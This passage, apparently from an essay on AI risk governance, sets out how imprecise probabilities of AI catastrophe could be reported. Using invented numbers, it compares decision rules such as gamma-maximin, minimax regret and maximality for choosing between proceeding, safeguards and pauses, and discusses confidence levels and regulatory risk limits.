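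AI risk assessments could also explain their evidence ratings better than the IPCC usually does. Skea and colleagues point to GRADE, a framework from medicine in which reviewers check a body of research for five problems: biased studies, conflicting results, evidence that addresses the question only indirectly, imprecise results, and unpublished results. For AI catastrophe, indirectness is probably the biggest problem, because a test on a present system may reveal little about a much more capable one. Naming the problem, rather than just calling the evidence "limited", shows researchers what kind of study would raise the rating.

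AI systems change too quickly for the IPCC's timetable to work for them. An IPCC report takes three to four years to produce, and the final volume of the Seventh Assessment Report is due in late 2029. An AI panel would need to review its ratings at least once a year, without negotiating every sentence with governments.

A panel that followed this advice would keep the evidence and agreement ratings, the written explanation and the separate treatment of extreme outcomes. It would replace the likelihood terms with numbers and drop the confidence scale, which even its regular users confuse with probability. Its finding might read as follows, with invented numbers:

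"AI could cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100 (limited evidence, low agreement). Our 20 members' best estimates run from 0.1% to 25%, and we could not agree on a narrower range. The evidence is limited mainly because it comes from AI systems much less capable than those that could cause such a disaster."

The IPCC's rules would allow the first sentence but not a likelihood term to go with it. The second sentence presents the estimates as the members' own, not as a finding of the panel. A government that reads only the first sentence learns that experts disagree. The second adds that their estimates range from one in a thousand to one in four, so the government can start to work out which precautions would be worth taking at both ends of that range.

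## Choosing an action when the probability is an interval

Suppose a government accepts that the probability of an AI catastrophe lies between 1 and 20%, and that the evidence doesn't favour any value in that range over another. It still has to decide how to regulate AI companies. With a single probability, it could work out the expected loss from each action and choose the action with the smallest. With an interval, an action that looks best at 1% may look reckless at 20%, so the government also needs a rule for choosing. Philosophers, statisticians and economists have proposed several rules, which can lead to actions as different as doing nothing and halting AI development, even with the same numbers.

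### Four actions and their break-even probabilities

This example uses invented numbers and arbitrary units. A catastrophe causes a loss of 100 units, and has probability p if the government lets companies proceed. Safeguards reduce the probability to 0.5p, at a loss of 3 units. A partial pause reduces it to 0.3p, at a loss of 6 units, and a full pause reduces it to 0.1p, at a loss of 8 units.

| Action | Expected loss | At p = 1% | At p = 10.5% | At p = 20% |
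|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100p | 1 | 10.5 | 20 |
| Add safeguards | 3 + 50p | 3.5 | 8.25 | 13 |
| Partial pause | 6 + 30p | 6.3 | 9.15 | 12 |
| Full pause | 8 + 10p | 8.1 | 9.05 | 10 |

The break-even probability of two actions is the value of p at which their expected losses are equal. For proceeding and safeguards, 100p = 3 + 50p, so p = 6%. Proceeding is better below 6%, and adding safeguards is better above it. A full pause beats safeguards when p is above 12.5%. The partial pause beats safeguards only above 15% and beats the full pause only below 10%, so it is never the best of the four.

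An interval of 1 to 5% would settle the choice, because proceeding has the smallest expected loss at every value in it. An interval of 7 to 12% would also settle it, in favour of safeguards, as would 13 to 20%, in favour of a full pause. The government therefore only needs to know whether p is below 6%, between 6% and 12.5%, or above 12.5%. An interval of 1 to 20% leaves all three possible.

The comparison has to use the same p for both actions. With an interval of 1% to 5%, the expected loss runs from 1 to 5 for proceeding and from 3.5 to 5.5 for safeguards. Proceeding has the lower expected loss at every p in the interval, but the two ranges overlap, so someone who saw only the ranges might think the choice was open. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) uses the name "interval dominance" for the rule that compares whole ranges, and shows that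 it can fail to reject options that more careful rules reject.

The break-even probabilities also depend on how bad a catastrophe would be. If the loss were 1,000 units instead of 100, these probabilities would fall to 0.6% and 1.25%, and a full pause would be best across nearly the whole interval. Someone who thinks extinction would be hundreds of times worse than a full pause may therefore find 1 to 20% precise enough. The rest of this example keeps the loss at 100 units, where the interval makes the choice difficult.

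### Rules that pick one action

Write L(a, p) for the expected loss of action a at probability p. Gamma-maximin picks the option with the best worst-case expected value over the credal set. In terms of losses, it picks the action a that minimises

max L(a, p), taken over all p from 1% to 20%.

Every action in the example has its largest loss at 20%. Those losses are 20, 13, 12 and 10, so gamma-maximin selects the full pause, which has the smallest. Troffaes compares this rule to a game against nature, in which nature chooses the distribution in the set that is worst for you.

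The most optimistic rule, gamma-maximax, uses each action's best case instead. It minimises the smallest value of L(a, p), which here is the loss at 1%, so it selects proceeding, with a loss of 1.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between these two rules. Pittarelli (2013), in *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities*, applies it to credal sets. You choose a weight α between 0 and 1 for the worst case, and pick the action that minimises

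α × (largest expected loss) + (1 − α) × (smallest expected loss).

The Hurwicz rule is gamma-maximin when α = 1 and the most optimistic rule when α = 0. In the example, it picks proceeding if α is below about 0.26, safeguards if α is between 0.26 and 0.61, and the full pause if α is higher.

Pittarelli considers this adjustable caution an advantage. But the expected losses here all rise in a straight line with p, so choosing α has the same effect as choosing one probability from the interval. A weight of 0.5, for example, gives the same choice as the midpoint, 10.5%, where safeguards have the smallest loss. A government that cannot justify a single probability will therefore struggle to justify a single α. It could reply that α expresses how cautious it wants to be, not how likely a catastrophe is. The equivalence no longer holds if some actions do worst at the top of the interval and others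 at the bottom.

Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage developed, measures how far each action falls short of the best one available. The regret of action a at probability p is

R(a, p) = L(a, p) − (the smallest expected loss of any available action at p).

Minimax regret picks the action whose largest regret is smallest. At 1% the best action is to proceed, with a loss of 1, so safeguards have a regret of 2.5. At 20% the best action is a full pause, with a loss of 10, so safeguards have a regret of 3. In this example, each action's regret is largest at one end of the interval, so we don't need to check the values in between. The largest regrets are 10 for proceeding, 3 for safeguards, 5.3 for the partial pause and 7.1 for the full pause, so the rule picks safeguards.

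### Rules that permit several actions

The next two rules only reject actions, and may leave more than one. An action a is E-admissible if it is best under at least one distribution in the credal set. For the example, this means there is some p in the interval at which

L(a, p) ≤ L(b, p) for every other action b.

Proceeding is best for p from 1 to 6%, safeguards from 6 to 12.5%, and the full pause from 12.5 to 20%, so all three pass this test. The partial pause fails because it is not best at any p in this range.

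Maximality rejects an action a only if a single alternative b beats it everywhere, so that

L(b, p) < L(a, p) for every p in the interval.

No alternative beats the partial pause at every probability in the interval. Proceeding beats it only below about 8.6%, safeguards only below 15%, and the full pause only above 10%. Maximality therefore permits all four actions.

*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) explains that an action can pass the maximality test by beating different rivals at different probabilities. An E-admissible action has to match or beat all its rivals at the same probability. The partial pause beats the full pause at 5% and beats safeguards at 18%, but there is no p at which it beats both. With only two options, the two rules always agree.

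| Rule | What it picks or permits | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma-maximin | Full pause | Worst expected loss is 10 |
| Most optimistic | Proceed | Best expected loss is 1 |
| Hurwicz | Depends on α | Switches at about 0.26 and 0.61 |
| Minimax regret | Safeguards | Largest regret is 3 |
| Midpoint | Safeguards | Loss at 10.5% is 8.25 |
| E-admissibility | All but the partial pause | The partial pause is never best |
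| Maximality | All four | No single rival beats any of them everywhere |

### Should the partial pause be allowed?

Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, argues that nobody should choose an option that is best under none of the probabilities they take seriously, just as nobody should believe something they have ruled out. Suppose you may take one of two bets, or neither, on an event whose probability could be anything from 0 to 100%. The first bet wins $55 if the event happens and loses $45 if it doesn't. The second wins $55 if the event doesn't happen and loses $45 if it does. Whatever the probability, at least one of the bets has an expected gain of $5 or more, so refusing both is never best and E-admissibility rejects it. But each bet has an expected loss at some probabilities, so maximality permits refusing both and gamma-maximin requires it.

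Levi then changes the bets so that each wins $45 or loses $55. If the probability is near 50%, both bets have an expected loss and refusing is best. E-admissibility now permits refusal. Maximality permits the same choices as before, although the bets are much worse. Levi considers this a serious defect, because maximality leaves out information that clearly matters to the choice.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, prove a theorem that strengthens the case against the partial pause. If the credal set includes its boundaries and an option isn't E-admissible, then some random mixture of the E-admissible options has a better expected value at every probability in the set. In the AI example, the government could toss a fair coin to choose between safeguards and a full pause. The expected loss would be

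½(3 + 50p) + ½(8 + 10p) = 5.5 + 30p,

which is 0.5 less than the loss from the partial pause at every p. The coin needn't even be fair. Any chance of safeguards between about 40 and 66% would also beat the partial pause throughout the interval.

Maximality and E-admissibility agree if people can choose mixtures of the available options, for example by flipping a coin to decide between two of them. Peter Walley, who defended maximality, thought it reasonable to assume they can. Few governments would choose an AI policy at random, though, and voters would probably object if one did. Levi thinks cases where people can choose mixtures are the exception, so his objection to options like the partial pause doesn't depend on them.

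Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, gives two reasons to prefer maximality. First, it permits the common preferences in Ellsberg's urn, where many people pick the bet with the known chance of winning both times. E-admissibility cannot allow the two preferences together, because no single distribution makes both bets better than their alternatives. Second, under E-admissibility, whether you may choose one option over another can depend on a third. In the AI example, the government may choose the partial pause if its only alternative is safeguards, or if its only alternative is the full pause, but not if both are available. Levi accepts this dependence. Choosing an E-admissible option doesn't commit you to thinking it is best under every probability, so he sees no reason why your choices from different sets of options should fit a single ranking.

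E-admissibility can also reject a safe option in favour of dangerous ones. Pittarelli describes a coin whose chance of heads lies between 40 and 60%, with two bets that could each have an expected loss of 197, and a third option whose expected value never falls below 0. The third option is never best, so Levi's theory rejects it. The philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin thought this showed too little aversion to risk. The partial pause is a weaker example of the same problem. Its largest expected loss is 12, compared with 13 for safeguards and 20 for proceeding, but the full pause is safer still. Levi's case seems stronger here. Before choosing a partial pause, an official should be able to name a probability at which it is the best policy, or some benefit that the loss figures leave out.

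### The least defensible number

In the AI example, gamma-maximin uses only the top of the interval. It picks the full pause whether the interval runs from 1 to 20%, from 0.001 to 20% or from 19 to 20%. But if the top fell to 12%, the largest losses would be 12 for proceeding, 9 for safeguards, 9.6 for the partial pause and 9.2 for the full pause, so the rule would pick safeguards. The choice between safeguards and a full pause therefore depends on whether the analysts put the top above or below 12.5%.

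The top of the interval is often the number that analysts can least defend. If they built the interval from the full spread of expert opinion, one expert with an extreme view could trigger a full pause, however many others gave lower estimates. The most optimistic rule has the opposite problem, because it selects proceeding as long as any expert's estimate is below 6%.

Worst-case reasoning can also give up a large possible gain for a slightly better worst case. Pittarelli compares an option worth between 4.8 and 6 with one worth between 4.7 and 950. Gamma-maximin picks the first because its worst case is better by 0.1. The Hurwicz rule picks the second unless α, the weight on the worst case, is above about 0.9999. Mogensen concludes that rationality surely doesn't require such extreme pessimism, even if it permits it.

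Defenders of gamma-maximin can reply that a poorly supported upper end is a fault in the interval, not the rule. If the evidence can't rule out 20%, a government that ignores 20% is claiming to know something it doesn't. This is a fair answer when the analysts can explain why 20% is plausible and 30% isn't. Defenders also point to repeated choices, where gamma-maximin avoids some losses that more permissive rules allow. A government could also require better support for the ends of its interval when more is at stake, so that its choice doesn't depend on a guess.

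Whatever the interval, a worst-case analysis is fair only if it also covers the losses caused by caution. Suppose the full pause itself causes a loss of between 8 and 15 units, because nobody knows how many medical advances it would delay. Its largest expected loss is then 15 + 10 × 20% = 17, so gamma-maximin selects the partial pause, whose largest expected loss is 12. Using a range for the danger of AI but a single optimistic figure for the loss from pausing biases the result towards a pause.

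### Regret and the list of options

Minimax regret seems to suit a government that fears both overreacting and underreacting. If it chooses safeguards, it will never be more than 3 units worse off in expectation than with the best of the four actions. But removing an option that nobody was going to choose can change which action has the smallest maximum regret.

Suppose the legislature makes it illegal to let AI companies proceed without restrictions. Safeguards are now the best action at a probability of 1%, with an expected loss of 3.5, so the regrets of the other actions fall at that probability.

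| Action | Largest regret with four actions | Largest regret without "proceed" |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 10 | – |
| Add safeguards | 3 | 3 |
| Partial pause | 5.3 | 2.8 |
| Full pause | 7.1 | 4.6 |

The rule now picks the partial pause. Nothing about the partial pause or safeguards has changed, and the legislature removed an option that the rule had already rejected. An official who wants a partial pause could bring one about by leaving "proceed" out of the briefing paper. Minimax regret would also pick the partial pause from the original four actions if the top of the interval rose above about 26%. In both cases it picks an action that isn't best at any probability.

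A defender can answer that regret should depend on what you could have done. People judge a government by the opportunities it missed, and proceeding is not a missed opportunity once the law forbids it. This defence is reasonable if the list contains every action the government could really take, but weak if officials can add or remove options freely. Anyone using the rule should therefore settle the list before calculating regrets. Gamma-maximin doesn't have this problem, because an action's score doesn't depend on the other actions in the list.

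### When the rule permits almost everything

E-admissibility avoids these quirks but leaves the government free to let companies proceed, to add safeguards or to halt development. Two governments with the same evidence and values could make opposite choices, and the rule would permit both. A minister who owned shares in an AI company could let it proceed for that reason without misstating the evidence.

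Critics of imprecise credences call this paralysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that being able to represent incomparable options is one reason to adopt imprecise credences. That defends the credences but doesn't help the minister choose. The philosopher Seamus Bradley examined these rules in a thesis that also covers climate decisions. His conclusions were largely negative, and he called decisions under such severe uncertainty "inevitably difficult".

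The permissive rules at least show which evidence would help. Both would rule out proceeding if research raised the bottom of the interval above 6%, and both would rule out a full pause if it lowered the top below 12.5%. Narrowing the interval from 1–20% to 2–18% might look like progress, but it would not rule out any more options.

A decision maker can also apply a second rule to the actions that remain. Levi chooses among E-admissible options by their worst cases, which here would lead to the full pause. Applying minimax regret to the same three actions would lead to safeguards. Either choice would be subject to the weakness of the rule used to make it. The government could instead decide on grounds that the loss figures leave out, such as its promises, the rights of the people it would restrict, or how easily a later government could reverse the action.

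### When a pause might raise the risk

The example has assumed so far that every precaution lowers the probability of catastrophe. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, describes how a pause on AI development could raise it. A pause might give safety researchers time to catch up and governments time to prepare. But it might come too early, when AI systems are too unlike the dangerous ones for researchers to learn much from them. Computing power and better algorithms could accumulate and allow a sudden leap in capabilities when the pause ends. Cautious developers are also more likely to obey a pause, which would give reckless ones time to overtake them.

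Someone who has weighed all this might have a credence of 45 to 65% that a pause lowers the risk. DiGiovanni offers this as an illustration and isn't sure that people's beliefs about a pause should be this indeterminate.

To see what such doubts do to a decision, take the AI example at p = 20%, where the full pause looked best. Suppose a successful pause cuts the probability of catastrophe to 2%, as before, but one that backfires raises it to 22%. If q is the credence that the pause succeeds, its expected loss is

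8 + 2q + 22(1 − q) = 30 − 20q.

Proceeding has an expected loss of 20, so the break-even credence is 50%. The pause has an expected loss of 21 at q = 45%, which is slightly worse than proceeding, and 17 at q = 65%, which is clearly better. Maximality and E-admissibility therefore permit both actions when these are the only two options. Gamma-maximin, which previously picked the full pause, now picks proceeding because the pause's worst-case expected loss is 21. Thus a rule that people associate with precaution can recommend against a precaution that might backfire.

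The choice depends on how much a pause would raise or lower the risk, as well as on the credence that it would lower it. If a failed pause raised the probability from 20% to 38%, an increase as large as the reduction from a successful pause, the expected loss from pausing would be at least 22.6 and proceeding would be better throughout the interval. If a failed pause left the probability at 20%, the expected loss from pausing would be at most 19.9 and pausing would be better throughout the interval. People who argue about whether a pause would help or backfire should therefore also say by how much.

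A little more evidence may not settle the choice either. DiGiovanni imagines that the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause goes from nearly 34,000 signatures to 40,000. If you give some weight to the signatories' opinions, your interval might move from 45–65% to 46–66%. The new interval still contains 50%, so maximality still permits both actions.

### Mogensen's argument from long-term effects

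Mogensen takes doubt about the direction of an action's effects much further, in an argument that compares two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation hands out bed nets and can save a young child's life for about $4,500. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 to grant a critically ill child's wish. Most people who want to do as much good as possible would choose the bed nets without hesitation.

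The argument's first premise is that an impartial person has to count all the consequences of a donation, and that most of what is at stake lies in the distant future. Even a tiny change in the risk of human extinction could matter more than the lives the nets save directly. Mogensen cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives.

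The second premise is that nobody knows whether bed nets raise or lower that risk. When fewer children die, the population may grow, or it may shrink because parents choose to have fewer children. A larger population could strain the environment or produce more inventions, and the inventions could make extinction more or less likely. Mogensen thinks that with evidence this ambiguous, a reasonable credal set will contain some distributions under which Make-A-Wish does more good.

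The final premise is maximality, which permits either charity if some distributions favour one and some favour the other. An impartial donor who follows this rule has no reason to prefer the bed nets. Mogensen concludes that nobody has a compelling decision theory that gives serious weight to the long term, reflects how uncertain it is, and still supports the usual rankings of charities. This is not a recommendation to give to Make-A-Wish. Mogensen also admits to having no proof that the credal set must be so wide, and relies on the reader's intuition that it should be.

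DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, extends the conclusion to every choice made for impartial altruistic reasons, including work on AI risk. The argument rests on unawareness, meaning that people describe many possible outcomes only vaguely and have not thought of others at all. DiGiovanni argues that to prefer one action, you need reason to expect that an idealised version of yourself, able to add up all the consequences, would find it better. On this view, your understanding of the consequences is too coarse to give you that reason, so you should treat the actions as incomparable.

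DiGiovanni rejects the natural response that the unknown good and bad effects cancel out, because not knowing which way they point is different from knowing that they balance. If you discovered one new effect, you would have to revise your views about the others you hadn't thought of, and any earlier balance would disappear. Although you have to choose something, your choice need not reveal which option you think is better. You can choose without believing that your choice has better consequences overall, as people do when they pick one of two jobs they can't rank.

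When maximality permits several actions, you could still have reason to be honest, keep your promises or relieve suffering that you can see. In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni suggests using such considerations to choose among the permitted actions, and also mentions minimax regret and hedging as possibilities to explore.

### Objections to maximality

The argument for cluelessness depends heavily on maximality, which *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* criticizes. Its first objection is that the rule can permit you to reject a choice that every distribution but one overwhelmingly favors. For example, if an action could spare a group of people a lifetime of torture, but its expected effect under one distribution is to add a nanosecond of torture, maximality permits you to do nothing.

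The AI example produces a milder case if the interval runs from 5.9 to 20%. Proceeding would then be better than safeguards by 0.05 units at the bottom of the interval and worse by 7 units at the top, yet maximality would permit both. If new evidence raised the bottom to 6.1%, maximality would forbid proceeding. According to the essay, it is implausible that such a small change should matter so much when far stronger evidence may make no difference. The jump is even harder to accept if the ends of the interval are vague, because then nobody can say exactly where it happens.

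The essay proposes that one action can be better than another to a greater or lesser degree, even when neither is better under every distribution. A simple version ranks actions by the midpoints of their expected values. If the credence that a pause succeeds is 45–65%, the midpoint is 55%. Pausing then has an expected loss of 19, compared with 20 for proceeding, so it ranks slightly higher. Maximality ignores this small advantage and treats 45–65% the same as 1–99%.

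In the comments on the essay, a defender of maximality replies that nothing in a credal set marks any distribution as an outlier, because each is simply a belief that the evidence allows. If one were less plausible, it shouldn't have been in the set, and taking it out would remove the veto. The essayist doubts this, since people who can separate plausible distributions from implausible ones can probably also tell which are barely plausible. But someone who could say how much more plausible each distribution was could use those weights to average the distributions into a precise credence. The graded approach therefore must use some information about plausibility, but not enough to produce a single number.

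Another commenter points out that a ranking by midpoints can reverse when the same background event is added to both actions. Suppose the credal set is built from four distributions, under which action A has expected values of 1, −1, −1 and −1, and action B has 0, 0, 0 and −2. The midpoint of A's range is 0 and the midpoint of B's is −1, so A ranks higher. Now add to both actions an event worth −1, −1, 1 and 1 under the four distributions. A's values become 0, −2, 0 and 0, and B's become −1, −1, 1 and −1. A's midpoint is now −1 and B's is 0, so B ranks higher. The essay's writer accepts that this can happen and notes that it happens only where maximality gives no ranking.

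The essay also raises an objection to maximality based on everyday choices. Strange possibilities that nobody has thought of could affect the consequences of wearing a seat belt. Defenders of maximality must either accept that these possibilities make that choice indeterminate too, which would make the rule absurd, or explain where cluelessness begins. DiGiovanni answers that people can trust their comparisons when they understand how an action works and have a record of success in similar cases. Both conditions hold for seat belts, but neither holds for the total effect of an action on the distant future.

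A government that wants to prevent an AI catastrophe in the next 25 years understands AI much less well than road accidents, but it doesn't have to weigh every consequence until the end of time. Its credal set may therefore be small enough for maximality to reject some actions. For example, maximality would reject proceeding if the government could show that p was above 6%.

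## Matching confidence to the stakes and to fixed risk limits

Every rule for making decisions with a probability range starts from a given range, but analysts can often offer more than one. A team might put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 3 to 10% with medium confidence and at 1 to 20% with high confidence. The team can be more confident in the wider range because it is a weaker claim. A government must then decide which range to act on. If the law sets a maximum acceptable probability, the government must also decide which part of the range has to stay below it.

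### A thousand times the stakes

In *Confidence and decision* (2013), the decision theorist Brian Hill proposes that the higher the stakes of a decision, the more confidence you should have in a probability judgement before relying on it. Confidence here means how sure you are of the judgement, not how probable the event is.

Hill imagines a regional governor deciding whether to allow a factory whose fumes could damage nearby maize. The meteorologists disagree somewhat about the chance that the fumes will reach the fields, but the governor considers "at most 1 in 100,000" a fair summary of their estimates and approves the factory. The project falls through, and a new proposal would use the land to grow genetically modified maize. Its pollen is exactly as likely to reach the fields as the fumes were, but the benefits and the possible damage are both a thousand times larger.

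Multiplying every gain and loss by a thousand never changes which action has the best expected value, so a governor who approves the factory by maximising expected value has to approve the maize too. Gamma-maximin with a fixed interval gives the same result. Hill thinks the governor may reasonably refuse the maize, because an estimate can be good enough for deciding on the factory but not on the maize.

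An urn shows the arithmetic. It holds a million balls, and the governor knows for certain that at most 10,000 are red and the rest are blue. Advisers who haven't counted them estimate that at most ten are red. A small bet wins $10,000 on blue and loses $1 million on red. If the governor trusts the advisers, its worst-case value is

0.99999 × $10,000 − 0.00001 × $1,000,000 = $9,989.90.

A large bet wins $10 million on blue and loses $1 billion on red. With so much at stake, the governor might rely only on the certain limit of 10,000 red balls, which gives a worst-case value of

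0.99 × $10 million − 0.01 × $1 billion = −$100,000.

The governor therefore takes the small bet and refuses the large one. Hill assumes that losing a billion dollars is exactly a thousand times as bad as losing a million, so an ordinary dislike of huge losses can't explain the difference.

But a thousand small bets on the same ball add up to the large bet, so a governor who judges them one at a time will accept them all and end up with the gamble they refused. An AI company could exploit this by seeking approval for many modest upgrades instead of one big one. Anyone who adopts Hill's approach therefore has to judge the stakes of the whole series.

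### Two ranges for one catastrophe

In *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, Hill (2019) represents a person's beliefs by several nested credal sets, with more confidence attached to the larger sets. Hill compares them to circles in a scientific community, with the leading scientists at the centre, then all full professors, then all active researchers. The community holds a probability judgement with high confidence if all active researchers accept it, but with limited confidence if the leading scientists are the only circle that agrees on it.

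To make a decision, you assess the stakes, find the level of confidence they require, and apply a rule such as gamma-maximin to the credal set for that level. You only need to rank the sets by confidence, whereas a second-order distribution would require numerical weights.

*Climate Change Assessments*, by Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, applies this to findings of the IPCC, which often attaches a confidence rating to a probability. In its Fifth Assessment Report, the IPCC had medium confidence that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air was "very unlikely" (a probability of 0 to 10%) to warm the world by more than 6°C. The paper uses invented distributions that fit the published findings to show how the range for the same outcome could widen to 0 to 20% at high confidence.

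They found no case in which the IPCC had given both ranges for one outcome, and recommend that it do so where the evidence allows. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (Hill, 2025) quotes the Sixth Assessment Report as calling warming above 1.5°C virtually certain with high confidence and warming below 5°C very likely with medium confidence. These findings give someone planning for warming above 5°C no high-confidence figure.

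For the government choosing among four AI policies, the two ranges give these largest expected losses:

| Action | 3 to 10%, medium confidence | 1 to 20%, high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 10 | 20 |
| Add safeguards | **8** | 13 |
| Partial pause | 9 | 12 |
| Full pause | 9 | **10** |

Gamma-maximin picks safeguards if medium confidence is enough, and a full pause if the stakes require high confidence. This weakens the objection that the rule is always too pessimistic, because it uses the 20% figure only when the stakes justify it.

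More permissive rules become less decisive as the stakes rise. E-admissibility permits either proceeding or adding safeguards with the narrow range, and also permits a full pause with the wide one. In one version of the model in *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill 2016), people have no settled preference when their confidence falls short of what the stakes require.

Applying the model also requires a measure of the stakes. In 2013 Hill used the worst consequence of each option, but said other measures were possible. This measure works badly for the AI example. The worst outcome of either proceeding or a full pause is a catastrophe, with a loss of 100 after proceeding and 108 after a pause. If any loss above 101 called for high confidence, the government would judge proceeding by the narrow range and every precaution by the wide one. Proceeding would then tie with the full pause,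 at 10 each, only because the government had used the narrow range's lower probability of catastrophe for proceeding. Comparing policies fairly requires one level of confidence for the whole choice, as in the 2016 version.

Even then, the worst consequence is a crude measure, because it could be the same for every decision about advanced AI, whether the government is halting development or only requiring companies to report accidents. A better measure might be how much the decision could change the outcome, which would let officials use the narrow range for minor rules.

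### Who sets the required confidence

Bradley and colleagues want scientists to supply the probability ranges, and they want the people affected, or their representatives, to decide how much confidence a decision needs. They consider this a value judgement because it reflects how willing people are to act on uncertain beliefs. IPCC authors who publish a probability at only one confidence level partly make that judgement for their readers. Bradley and colleagues therefore suggest asking policymakers at the start of an assessment which confidence levels would be useful.

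This division of labour also makes disagreements clearer. If one adviser offers 3 to 10% and another 1 to 20%, the first may have better evidence or may be less cautious. A minister can tell which if both advisers give a range at each level of confidence.

A legislature could set some confidence requirements before anyone sees the ranges, for example by requiring high confidence for any decision that could substantially change the risk of mass death. If it waited, an official who wanted safeguards could look at the table and declare medium confidence sufficient, while one who wanted a pause could insist on high confidence. Setting the requirements first would stop officials from choosing a level to suit the result, but it wouldn't settle how much caution is right.

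Defining "medium" and "high" confidence is much harder. Bradley and colleagues acknowledge that there is no common scale for confidence, so two expert teams may use the same word differently. Miersch and colleagues point out that IPCC confidence ratings often rest on expert judgement, not on a process that others could repeat. The labels in the example also require better evidence than AI researchers have, since the IPCC's guidance wouldn't allow them to assign any level of confidence to a probability of extinction.

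*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, a critique of the proposal, doubts that such a scale is possible. Experts can reach different distributions from the same evidence because they start from different assumptions or interpret it differently, and there is no accepted way to rank the results. Researchers have rarely combined all the evidence into a single distribution even for climate sensitivity, one of the best-studied quantities in climate science, so a family of ranked distributions seems a long way off.

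The critique's targets include *Combining probability with qualitative degree-of-certainty metrics in assessment* (Helgeson, Bradley and Hill, 2018), a follow-up that aims to make IPCC findings more consistent and easier to use in decisions. *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment* (Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, 2025) replies to a published comment on that paper. In it, they deny that they require any particular procedure for producing confidence ratings, and add that the IPCC used a version of the disputed procedure in its Sixth Assessment Report.

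Their basic idea still holds despite the critique, because the same evidence can support a cautious claim better than a bold one. A witness can be surer that a car was dark than that it was navy blue. But a government would need more than this idea to write "high confidence" into law. It could define the confidence levels by a procedure. "Medium" might mean the range that covers the middle half of a panel's estimates, and "high" the range that covers every estimate a member can defend in writing. Anyone could check whether the panel had followed the procedure, though the result would still depend on who sat on the panel.

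The stakes of extinction are so great that a schedule might always demand the highest confidence level. Bradley and colleagues note that ranges at very high confidence may be too wide to be informative. If the range at the highest level were 0 to 90%, gamma-maximin would recommend a full pause in the AI example, whatever the narrower ranges at lower levels were.

### A limit of 5 percent

Some laws might set a fixed limit on risk instead of comparing losses. Suppose a regulator may approve an AI system only if its chance of causing a catastrophe is at most 5%, and analysts estimate that chance at 1 to 8%. The midpoint of the range, 4.5%, is below the limit, but the upper end is above it. A real limit would presumably be much lower, but the same problem would arise.

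The law therefore has to state how much confidence it requires as well as the limit. Hill gives the example of a nuclear reactor part whose probability of failing under extreme conditions is estimated from statistical data at 0.02 to 0.05% at the 95% confidence level and 0.005 to 0.065% at the 99% level. Under a limit of 0.06%, the part would pass at the 95% level but fail at the 99% level. Hill suggests that a reactor might need a stricter level than a smelting plant using similar technology. AI analysts have no failure data from which to calculate such intervals, so the law would also have to specify how to build the range.

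| Rule | Result for 1 to 8% | Main error | How an applicant could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lower end must be within the limit | Pass | Approving dangerous systems | Lower the bottom |
| The midpoint must be within the limit | Pass | Either error, depending on where the truth lies in the range | Lower either end |
| The midpoint plus 2 points must be within the limit | Fail | Fewer wrong approvals, more wrong refusals | Lower either end |
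| The upper end must be within the limit | Fail | Refusing safe systems when evidence is thin | Lower the top |

Testing the lower end of a probability range against the risk limit is a poor rule for catastrophes, because an applicant who knew nothing could report "0 to 100%" and pass.

The midpoint rule can also reward applicants for claiming to know less. A system with a risk range of 3 to 8% has a midpoint of 5.5% and fails. If the applicant widens the range to 1 to 8%, the midpoint falls to 4.5% and the system passes, although nobody has found new evidence of safety.

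Testing the upper end removes that incentive and gives companies a reason to look for evidence that rules out high probabilities. But it also tempts them to leave out inconvenient possibilities and report 1 to 4.9%. A rival or campaigner who wants the system blocked has the opposite incentive, since one expert willing to defend 6% would be enough. The regulator can reduce both problems by having an independent team build the range and explain in writing why the upper end is neither lower nor higher.

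A regulator could also approve a system if the whole range is within the limit, refuse it if the whole range is above the limit, and approve it only with safeguards if the limit falls inside the range. In the AI example, safeguards halve the probability, so a range of 1 to 8% becomes 0.5 to 4%, which passes even the upper-end test. This gives the developer a reason to reduce the risk instead of arguing about the estimate.

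Applying a risk limit to the upper end of a probability range can count the same uncertainty twice. If legislators thought a 10% risk was tolerable but set the limit at 5% because estimates are unreliable, the limit already includes a margin for uncertainty. Refusing every system whose range extends above 5% would add a second margin. Legislators should therefore say whether the limit applies to the best estimate or to the upper end of the range.

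Applicants can also get under a limit by narrowing what the risk estimate covers. A system with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year would pass on a one-year permit, but over ten years the risk would reach about 9.6%. Ten companies whose systems each carried an independent 4.9% risk would all pass, yet the chance that at least one caused a catastrophe would be nearly 40%. To protect the public, a limit has to cover the total risk from all systems over a stated period, with some way to divide that total among companies.

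Work on AI risk assessment offers only partial guidance on these choices. Wisakanto and colleagues, who favour coarse bands for rare AI risks, recommend leaving an ample buffer for unforeseen dangers and weighing the results alongside separate acceptance criteria. They also note that regulations such as the EU's AI Act increasingly emphasise measuring uncertainty. But a band of 1 to 10% can't show whether a risk is above or below 5%, so a regulator who expects coarse bands should set the limit at the edge of one, such as 1%.

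Carmakers and aircraft software developers have standards that specify how much safety work each level of risk requires. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) point out that developers of the most advanced AI had no such standard and had to judge for themselves when they had done enough. Barrett and colleagues also knew of no standard guidelines for measuring confidence in a claim that an AI system is safe, and recommended creating some.

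### Seven components at 99.3 percent

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Barrett and colleagues studied how much confidence a decision maker could have in part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The argument is that if someone uses the AI for a new type of attack, the company will detect the attack and take the AI offline within seven days. It relies on the claims that monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff update the safety case within five more days, and they take the AI offline within another day.

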